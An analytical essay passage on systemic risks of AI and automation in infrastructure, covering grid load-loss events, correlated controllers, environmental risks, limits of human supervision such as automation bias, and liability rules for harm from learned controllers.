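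On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a power line. The line's controls tried several times to restore it, as they are designed to, because most faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. About 1,260 MW of data-centre demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites that disconnected at 60.

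Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of so many customers, which pushes frequency and voltage up. Neither rose to a dangerous level. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the rule for restoring lines and the rule for counting dips. Each rule makes sense on its own, so the event is a small example of what Perrow meant by complex interaction. Simple counters disconnected the data centres from the grid. The review does not mention AI in the sites' controls, although some of the sites may have been running AI programs.

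A similar but larger event happened on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another Virginia line and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. The loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, so this time a common-mode failure started a cascade. According to the times in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the two losses were 67 seconds apart. Both load figures are preliminary, and the regional grid operator, PJM, gives a slightly lower total of about 3,800 MW. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and there was no blackout. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu compared the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar plants, whose electronics had also disconnected during minor disturbances.

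These events make the third premise plausible, but they don't show that AI has made anything worse. Conventional rules can already fail together and set off cascades within seconds. An AI would add to the risk if it had authority over many connected sites, but the documented industrial controllers don't have that authority.

Even with the same connections, learned controllers could be worse because their responses are harder to predict. After the 2024 event, investigators could ask the data-centre owners how their controls worked, find the rule about three dips, and predict roughly when it would apply again. With a learned controller, engineers would have to find the response by testing sequences of dips, and they might not think to try three in 16 seconds. If several operators had trained their own controllers, the engineers would have to test each one separately and then all of them together.

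### Algorithms acting in step

Programs can also act in unison because they react to the same signal. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators concluded that a fund used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The program followed a fixed rule, so the case is evidence about automation rather than AI.

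The same thing could happen with heating. Suppose 100,000 homes each need half an hour of electric heating in the morning, at 5 kilowatts. If they start at random times over three hours, about one in six is heating at any moment, and together they draw about 83 MW. If a cheap tariff starts at 6 a.m. and every thermostat delays heating until then, the homes draw 500 MW at 6 a.m. and nothing half an hour later. The homes use the same amount of energy in both cases, and each thermostat has kept its owner's bill down.

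Learned controllers could arrive at this behaviour without anyone programming it. If developers train thermostats or home batteries separately but reward them all for a low bill, they may all learn to wait for the same cheap hour. A controller trained on past prices would also learn as if its own choices didn't affect the price, which is no longer true when a million batteries make the same choice. The risk is credible, but the documented grid events in Virginia came from fixed settings, so they provide little evidence of how often learned controllers would converge. Grid companies can also reduce the risk without changing the AI, such as by starting the cheap tariff at a slightly different time in each street.

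### Farms, forests and fisheries

Environmental researchers use the idea of systemic risk more broadly. In *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature on AI in farming, forestry and marine resources, and collected data on 339 companies that sell sensors, robots or AI-supported analysis to those industries. They identified five risks: biased algorithms, unequal access, cascading failures and attacks, misinformation, and a trade-off between efficiency and resilience.

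The paper applies Perrow's argument about cascades to farms with networked sensors. Even if every farm is well run, problems can spread through the links between them and into a regional food supply. The paper gives no example of this. Its evidence on bias is more concrete. For example, forest-monitoring models developed in Australia caused controversy when they were used in Indonesia, partly because they may not have suited conditions there. This is a case of distribution shift, and the same mistake could recur wherever a supplier sells the model.

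The trade-off between efficiency and resilience is probably the most important of the five for this premise, because it can arise even when the AI works as intended. Galaz and colleagues argue that managing land for the highest output of a few products tends, over time, to leave fewer species to pollinate crops or control pests and to make the land more vulnerable to drought or a new disease.

In a hypothetical region, farmers can choose between two varieties of a crop. Variety A yields 10 tonnes per hectare in a normal year and 2 in a drought, while variety B yields 8 and 6. If one year in five is dry, A averages 8.4 tonnes and B averages 7.6, so an AI adviser that aims for the highest average yield will recommend A to every farm. If half the land grew B instead, the region's average would fall by only about 5%, to 8.0 tonnes, but its drought harvest would double from 2 tonnes to 4. No single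 farmer has a reason to accept a lower average yield for the region's sake, and an AI that advises each farmer separately has no reason to recommend it.

Farmers were planting large areas with few crops long before AI, as Galaz and colleagues acknowledge. They claim that AI could accelerate the trend because automation benefits big, uniform farms most. They call many of the risks "tentative, and difficult to quantify with precision", which still seems fair. Their finding about principles for responsible AI has a clearer basis. They searched 186 published sets and found that environmental issues came up much less often than transparency, bias or accountability.

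*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society funded by the German research ministry, addresses similar risks. It defines systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from AI's integration into society, the economy and physical infrastructure, not from the electricity and water AI consumes. Its framework has three levels: structural conditions that make harm more likely, such as the dominance of a few companies and models; mechanisms that amplify and spread the harm; and the resulting damage to nature and people.

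One amplifying mechanism is the rebound effect, where greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. If AI halves the water needed per tonne of crop but farmers respond by growing three times as much, total water use rises by half. Another is path dependence, where an early choice becomes too expensive to reverse. A farm that has replaced its experienced staff and machinery with one company's system may have to keep using that system even if the soil is deteriorating.

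Schön and colleagues' method is better suited to identifying possible harms than to estimating how likely they are. They searched the literature between June and August 2025 without a systematic protocol, and the first author alone chose what to include. They then interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies: agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They say the interviews illustrate the framework and do not test it. They focus on large deep-learning systems such as language models, so their conclusions apply less directly to a small controller on a valve.

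Both papers describe slow harm that spreads through markets and landscapes. Such harm is harder to notice than a blackout, which is obvious within seconds and ends within days. In the crop example, the region would look more productive every year until the drought came.

### A shared way in

A shared model or supplier also gives an attacker a single way to target many utilities. The fault in the CrowdStrike file was accidental, but the file reached more than 8 million computers through a channel their owners trusted. An attacker who took over a similar channel for AI controllers could tamper with all the controllers at once. Fixed limits at each site would still restrict the damage, unless the attacker could change them through the same channel.

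Attackers also use AI. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, describes in *AI in the Breach* how an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to help break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One was a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Inside its office network, an AI model recognised a system that led towards the operational technology, the equipment that runs the water supply, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. The attempt to get through failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

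The AI contributed speed more than new methods. Dragos says that it relied on publicly known techniques and that current models do not provide new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The attacker used AI against a conventional utility, so the incident isn't evidence about the safety of AI controllers. But faster attacks make shared weaknesses more dangerous. If many utilities have the same flaw, an attacker who needs hours instead of weeks for each one can reach more of them before they fix it.

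### A forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expects a misconfigured AI system to shut down essential national services in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement gives no probability, data or method, and directs clients to a fuller report. Judged by the announcement alone, the forecast is the opinion of a company that sells advice about such risks. The announcement also gives no minimum size or duration for the shutdown, so people could disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast had come true.

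Gartner's main example is a model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions. That would require the model to have the power to disconnect customers, but the best-documented grid tools only advise operators. The announcement's claim that modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time is stronger than the evidence from control rooms supports. Its warning about "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" is more convincing, because an ordinary software error in a CrowdStrike update caused worldwide disruption. Gartner recommends testing changes on a simulated copy of the system first and giving authorised operators a way to override the AI. Both precautions are sensible even if the forecast is wrong.

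## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

Letting authorised operators override the AI, as Gartner advises, helps only if an operator notices the problem and acts in time. The fourth premise is that supervisors cannot always do this. This premise counts against AI only where AI removes a chance people used to have to correct problems. That seems most likely in processes slow enough for people to have run by hand, such as the distillation column at Yokkaichi.

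### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each of an AI's actions in advance, watch the AI and stop it if necessary, or review its record afterwards. At Yokkaichi, operators approved the AI's valve settings for six months and have watched it since. A review comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it may be the only way to judge a decision whose effects take years to appear.

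When a supervisor does nothing, an AI that needs approval waits, while one that is only monitored carries on. This difference disappears if the supervisor approves everything without checking it.

To correct an AI before it does harm, a supervisor needs a signal that something is wrong, time to act, an understanding of what the system is doing, the skill to take over, and the authority to do so. The lack of any one of these can prevent a correction. Operators in Ohio in 2003 had time but no signal, because their alarms had failed. Operators at Yokkaichi had the authority to stop the AI but phoned to ask first, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar valve movement was a mistake.

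Organisations can also split authority over an AI system between people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies a framework for human oversight to air traffic control. Controllers can accept, modify or override the AI's recommendation, but their supervisors may be the ones who decide whether to switch the system off. In that case, the controllers, who are the first to see a run of false alerts or implausible predictions, have to persuade a supervisor to act.

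### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make a supervisor's job harder. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can't automate everything, so they leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Both jobs are difficult. Skills fade without practice, and the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it. Operators are left with the abnormal situations, which need more skill than routine work. Someone who takes over also has to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

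Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until it reaches its limit and the operator suddenly faces a serious problem. Bainbridge noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

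Operators at Yokkaichi have lost a lot of practice. At the old pace of one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, they would have made about 140,000 rounds in four years. Operators who did this work before 2022 may still remember how, but those hired since may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift. Bainbridge made a similar point about the automated plants of her time, where supervisors relied on skills they had learned as manual operators.

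Her argument applies to all automation, so it doesn't show that AI is worse than a conventional controller. But AI can take over tasks that conventional automation could not do, such as adjusting the two valves at Yokkaichi, and those were the tasks that kept operators in practice.

CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. This training protects only some of those skills, because an operator can recognise a wrong reading and still be out of practice at running the process manually.

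### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. It is hard to avoid because accepting the advice is usually right. An operator who approves a valve setting every 15 minutes makes 32 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 of the AI's recommendations is wrong, the operator will see a bad one about every 31 shifts.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

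| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and deliberately made wrong unusually often, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how a hospital would perform with a real product.

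Gradual decline is also hard to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment with 48 physicians who used an AI that became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Half of the physicians had judged each case themselves before seeing the AI's advice. Their own judgements remained just as accurate, but they became less confident in them. An operator in that position might notice that something was wrong and blame themselves instead of the machine.

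A trial can show that people do better with AI advice without showing that they catch its mistakes. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With those figures, the AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time.

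These results may not fully apply to control rooms. A radiologist judges a single image and may not learn for months whether that judgment was right, while an operator can watch whether the liquid level responds as expected. That feedback gives operators a second chance to catch bad advice, if the process is slow enough.

### Experiments with operators

Direct studies of operators are mostly encouraging, but they provide little evidence of how operators handle bad advice. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions, the Dutch grid tool that suggests ways to relieve congestion. All eight senior operators who use it worked through 11 small tasks each in the control room. Nobody failed a task. Four operators made no errors and needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more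 often. Three of the eight also completed longer tasks and reported almost no workload.

The operators' trust in AI was moderate, at 69 out of 100, which may be healthier than complete trust. The sample is small but includes every user, so the results describe this control room well. Two of the five researchers work for TenneT, which runs the tool. More importantly for the fourth premise, the test included no case in which the AI gave poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge.

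*Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) describes simulations of ASTRA, a system that predicts up to an hour ahead where air traffic will become hard to manage and proposes changes to aircraft height, speed or route. Controllers, their supervisors and traffic-flow staff took part in the simulations, and the recommended solutions reduced controllers' workload and increased capacity and safety. The early warning also gives people time to examine a proposal, which they would not have if two aircraft were already on a collision course. But these average improvements, like the radiography results, do not show how many bad proposals controllers would reject.

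*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handled emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms with the non-critical ones filtered out, the third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus AI advice. Comparing the last two groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI. In the hardest of three scenarios, many alarms sounded at once, and the volunteers had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the cooling system.

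In an earlier paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, members of the same team found that AI support could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). But operators who depended on it too much could become less aware of what the plant was doing, and they would need that awareness if the AI failed.

The formaldehyde simulator tests only part of Bainbridge's argument. Each fault began 60 seconds after the test started, so the volunteers had no time to lose attention over a long, uneventful shift or to lose skills over years. Students may also behave differently from working operators. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it.

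The way a system presents its advice may also matter. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an online experiment in which some of the 290 participants received recommendations and others used a design built around testing hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. GridOptions resembles the hypothesis-based design because it shows operators evidence for and against several plans instead of asking them to accept or reject one.

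Simpler remedies have mixed support. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's can reduce overreliance, while detailed explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying the advice did not significantly improve overall performance. People who could request the advice tended to do so when they were unsure, and then followed it more often, whether or not it was correct.

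More evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, which also supported the GridOptions study. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, including simulated failures and cyberattacks, but gives no results from operators. A trial that exposed experienced staff to those failures and some bad advice would test the premise much better than the existing studies.

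### One real alarm in a hundred

Supervisors who are only watching depend on alarms, and a very accurate alarm can still be wrong almost every time it sounds. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, about 14 months of continuous operation, the supervisor can expect about 100 false alarms and one real one.

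| | Hours with an alarm | Hours without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Normal operation | 99.99 | 9,899.01 |

About 1% of alarms are real (0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99)). The detector is rarely wrong in any given hour, but normal hours are so common that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones.

An operator working 1,800 hours a year would hear about 18 of these alarms, but a real one only every five or six years. The chance of hearing no real alarm for nearly three years would be about 60%. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, so experience gives operators a strong reason to stop paying attention.

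It would still make sense to check all 101 alarms. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 17 hours over 14 months, which is little time to spend on catching a dangerous fault. But a control room has many detectors. A hundred like this one would produce about one alarm an hour, and a serious fault might set off dozens at once, when the operator has the least time to sort them. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error.

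Catching more faults would barely help, because even if a detector caught every fault, only one in 101 of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold. A second detector with the same accuracy could achieve this if the system sounded an alarm only when both detected a fault. The pair would miss about 2% of faults instead of 1%. But their errors would have to be independent, and two AI models that read the same faulty sensor would probably make the same mistake.

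### Seconds, minutes and years

The time available to a supervisor varies enormously between systems, and so does the main obstacle to a correction.

| System | How fast trouble develops | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Iberian grid, 2025 | 24 seconds from the first large loss of generation to separation from France and Morocco | No time to act |
| Column at Yokkaichi | Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes | Fading attention and skill |
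| Simulated fishery | 12 years from the first wrong quota to collapse | No clear signal |

The same trade-off exists within a single control room. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT's operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators had plenty of time a day ahead but uncertain forecasts, which improved as the time left to act ran out. Koster and colleagues therefore propose AI help that ranges from exploring several scenarios the day before to finding a single plan within five minutes of an unexpected outage.

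In the fastest cases, AI takes little away from supervisors, because they already relied on automatic protection. In the fishery, an agency could spend months considering each quota and still approve the wrong one, because the early decline is too small for a survey to show clearly. More reviewers would not help much, but better surveys or the experimental catches that Boettiger suggested might.

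The column falls between these extremes. Its operators once had enough time, information and practice to correct most problems themselves. With AI, they still have the time but can lose the practice, so the fourth premise is strongest here as a claim about AI.

### Dividing authority between people and machines

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching the supervisor's role to the task, based on how complex and risky it is, how quickly it needs a response, and how serious a mistake would be.

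| Person's role | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|
| No routine part in decisions | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds, stopping fast cascades |
| Supervises and can override | Steady operation, predictive maintenance |
| Must approve important actions | Restoring service, reconfiguring the system |
| Sets goals and limits | Crises and disaster recovery |

One proposal would allow more autonomy only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time, and where people keep the most consequential decisions. The proposal is conceptual rather than experimental, but it fits several of the cases.

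For the Iberian grid, it correctly assigns the response to machines, although automatic protection also contributed to the blackout. The most important human decisions came earlier, when people chose the permitted voltages and the protection settings. Sharma and Pursiainen associate setting goals and limits mainly with crises, but for fast systems people have to do this beforehand.

Human supervision of the Yokkaichi column has the weaknesses that Bainbridge described. A right to override does little good if the supervisor has stopped monitoring the process or forgotten how to run it. CISA and its partners are more cautious and advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If that meant approving every valve movement, supervisors would be somewhat more involved, but the thousands of routine approvals would create more opportunity for automation bias.

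The fishery is outside the proposal's intended scope, but it shows a limit of the approach. A quota has serious consequences and leaves plenty of time for review, so human approval seems appropriate, but the person approving it can't see the error. Later comparing the stock with the model's predictions would be more useful, but none of the four roles specifically provides for this.

Sharma and Pursiainen also expect systems to switch between roles as conditions change, with people taking command in a crisis. People would then regain control when they are under the most stress and may be out of practice. Sharma and Pursiainen propose simulator training and exercises to prepare them, but don't specify how much would be enough. A plant could start by switching its AI off during a quiet shift, with the safety systems still active, and measuring how long the operators take to steady the process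 by hand.

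## Who answers for the harm

When nobody corrects an AI in time, someone has to repair the damage and explain how it happened. The fifth premise is that existing rules do not settle who that is.

Answering for harm can mean three things. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to repair harm or compensate for it. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

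A person or company can often have to pay for harm, explain it or take the blame for it without doing the other two. A water company may have to pay for a flooded field under a law that does not require fault, even if its staff took every reasonable precaution. Its chief executive may have to explain the flood to parliament without owing anyone money. An engineer who ignored a crack in the dam deserves blame even if the dam holds. So even if the use of an AI made it hard to blame anyone, it could still be clear who has to pay.

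### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that learning machines upset these arrangements comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. An ordinary machine has a manual that describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual is in control and accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that learn, in five steps:

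1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Programmers cannot read what a neural network has learned, so they cannot check it for errors.
3. Useful machines have to keep learning in service, so their surroundings shape what they do, and they will make some mistakes along the way.
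4. People often cannot supervise such machines, which may be too fast or better informed than they are, or too numerous to supervise cheaply.
5. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do. In one of his examples, a lift that has learned an office building's traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this delay.

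Critics have objected to each step. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that people hold each other responsible in more ways than Matthias allows. For example, someone can owe an explanation without having controlled the outcome. The law also often makes employers pay for their employees' negligence. Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

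Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people can understand software through its purpose, design and effects without reading every number inside it. The engineers in the Google cooling tests did roughly this when they checked their networks against known facts about chillers.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that military robots will make mistakes, but compare them to other engineered products, for which somebody sets an acceptable failure rate. If that rate was too high, whoever set it is to blame, and if it was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias had rejected statistical answers because a good average does not guarantee against a particular error. He is right about that, but a water company that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding a town has still made a decision it can explain.

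Many industrial controllers also learn mostly in a simulator, before they control any equipment. The cooling controller is closer to what Matthias had in mind because its developers retrained it every day.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even if they don't direct it, because they decide whether to deploy it. The same seems true of a plant manager who switches on a controller. Where cost is the only obstacle to supervising a system, someone has chosen to save money by leaving it unsupervised.

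Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices about how to develop and use the technology. Infrastructure offers some support for this view. ENEOS Materials could have kept running its Yokkaichi plant without AI, since operators had for years adjusted by hand the two valves that the AI controls.

Matthias concedes some of these points in footnotes. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a warning, and taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. This leaves a narrower claim, that if a controller keeps learning in use and everyone involved took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame for a particular decision. That is a real consequence of using such machines, but people already live with blameless accidents, and the law can still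 determine who pays for them.

### Many hands and crumple zones

Two other problems look similar but have different causes. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described one of them, the "problem of many hands," in government. Even when no machine is involved, if many officials each contribute a little to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, although each controlled their own part.

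Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described almost the reverse in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

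These problems need different remedies. Clearly assigned duties and good records help when many people contributed to the harm. An operator who takes too much of the blame needs either more authority or less blame. A true responsibility gap would require rules that don't depend on anyone having had control, such as compensation without proof of fault.

### A flood at the reservoir

Suppose the hypothetical reservoir has the weaker of the two fixed limits described earlier, which opens the gates only when storage reaches 95 million of its 100 million cubic metre capacity. A learned controller uses the forecast of 10 million cubic metres of inflow over three days and holds water back, but a storm brings 30 million. The gates open too late, and 2.5 million cubic metres overflow, flooding 200 houses and burying part of a protected wetland in silt.

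Five parties had something to do with this.

| Party | What it could have foreseen | Records it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That the controller would trust a low forecast and save water | Training data, test results, versions of the model |
| Integrator, which connected the controller to the gates | That an opening at 95 million leaves too little room in a long storm | Settings, commands sent to the gates |
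| Dam operator | Local storms, past forecast errors, the controller's habits | Water levels, alarms, staff logs |
| Regulator | The danger of flooding, but the details only if it asked | Licence, inspection reports |
| Forecaster | How often its forecasts fall short, but not how others use them | Past forecasts and their errors |

The integrator is the most exposed to blame, because it could have foreseen the flood without understanding the neural network. At worst, the controller would release nothing until storage reached 95 million. That would leave 5 million of space, which an inflow of 10 million a day would fill in one day even with the gates releasing 5 million a day, the most the river can carry. A setting of 90 million would have prevented the overflow whatever the controller did. The dam operator shares the blame if it chose the higher setting to save more water, as does the regulator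 if it approved that setting without doing this calculation.

The operator on shift also had a warning, because as much water arrived on the first day as had been forecast for all three days. A manual release could still have prevented the overflow, and an inquiry could reasonably ask why nobody made one. But if the company had trained its staff to leave the controller alone, putting most of the blame on the operator would be a good example of what Elish describes.

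The forecaster's share of the responsibility depends on what would have happened with a better forecast. To find out, investigators could feed the correct figure of 30 million into the same controller. If the controller then released water early, the forecast was an essential part of the cause. If it still held water back, the controller was at fault as well. They would need the exact version of the model that was running and the inputs it received. A developer that retrains every day and keeps only the latest version could not supply that version.

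Many hands contributed to this accident, and the operator might become a scapegoat, but there is hardly any responsibility gap. The hard part is getting the records from five organisations, each of which has an interest in what the others' records show.

### Product liability in the EU

Residents of the town could try to claim compensation from the controller's maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

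The directive directly addresses much of Matthias's argument. A court judging whether a product was defective has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update, or a missing safety update, within its control.

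It also lets courts order defendants to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. Germany's new act goes further, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and will let courts order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and supervisory authorities that are not being sued. In the reservoir case, residents who sued the developer could ask for the integrator's settings and the dam operator's logs. However, third parties may withhold their own trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption of defect.

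The directive has large gaps for infrastructure. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for business. The council therefore could not claim for its pumping station, although a family could claim for its house. The forecast probably isn't a product, because the directive excludes information. Claimants generally have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. They must also claim within ten years of the product going on the market, though this limit is longer for injuries that are slow to appear.

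Manufacturers also have a development-risk defence, which lets them escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states can depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Harm caused by the same learned controller could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

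EU countries are adopting the new product liability rules at different speeds. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants in a late country would generally have to rely on that country's old law. The new rules also cover only products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, so many controllers already in use fall outside them.

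The dam operator is in a different position because it used the controller but did not make it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still decides most fault-based claims against operators. The EU AI Act sets duties meant to prevent harm, but it does not give flooded residents a right to compensation.

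The United Kingdom may follow the EU on product liability. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission opened a consultation that proposes strict liability for software and AI. A final report is expected in late 2027.

### Negligence and public authorities in Australia

In common-law countries, claims against an operator usually rest on negligence. Australian courts ask whether the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions. They have already applied this test in a case about a dam whose engineers had to decide how far to trust a forecast.

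In January 2011, releases from Wivenhoe Dam contributed to severe flooding in Brisbane. Thousands of residents and businesses sued. In 2019 a judge in New South Wales found the dam's engineers negligent, partly because they gave too little weight to rainfall forecasts when deciding how much water to release. The state of Queensland and the state-owned company SunWater settled for A$440 million. But Seqwater, which operated the dam, appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the claimants had not proved that it was negligent.

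The dam had human engineers, a written manual and no learned controller, yet the courts took ten years and reached opposite conclusions. So uncertainty about who answers for a flood already exists without AI, and an AI would have to make it noticeably worse to support the fifth premise.

Regulators are harder to sue than operators. In 2002 the High Court of Australia held that neither the state nor the local council owed a duty of care to people who had caught hepatitis A from oysters grown in a polluted lake, although both could have used their powers to reduce the pollution. Several Australian states also protect public authorities by statute. For some claims, an authority is liable only if its decision was so unreasonable that no comparable authority could have thought it reasonable. The reservoir's regulator would probably escape liability for approving the setting of 95 million, even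 if it had to explain itself to parliament.

### Could the developer call it unforeseeable?

Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning gives developers a new defence against negligence claims. A claimant must show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. But the software changes as it interacts with its environment and receives rewards, so the policy it learns depends partly on influences other than the developer. The developer could blame those influences, and a court might agree that the harm was unforeseeable. They add that foreseeability was already ambiguous in environmental cases.

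Their own fishery example doesn't fit this defence well. Its developers train the policy on a simulated fishery, and managers then use it to look up the quota for the stock they observe. The policy doesn't have to change after training, and the developers choose the simulator and the reward. The error that ruined the simulated fishery described earlier was in the simulator, and the developers could have looked for it there.

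Courts also don't require anyone to foresee the exact sequence of events, only harm of the same general kind. The High Court of Australia applied this rule in 1961 to a driver who had caused a crash, after which another car killed a doctor who had stopped to help. A dam developer could hardly deny that a controller that holds water back might cause a flood.

The frequency of such a flood is also foreseeable. Suppose one three-day forecast in 1,000 falls short by at least 20 million cubic metres. A year has about 122 three-day periods, so this would happen about once every eight years. If the reservoir is at least 80% full a third of the time, and its level is unrelated to the forecast errors, the dangerous combination would occur about once every 25 years. Like a conventional engineer, the developer can't know which storm it will be.

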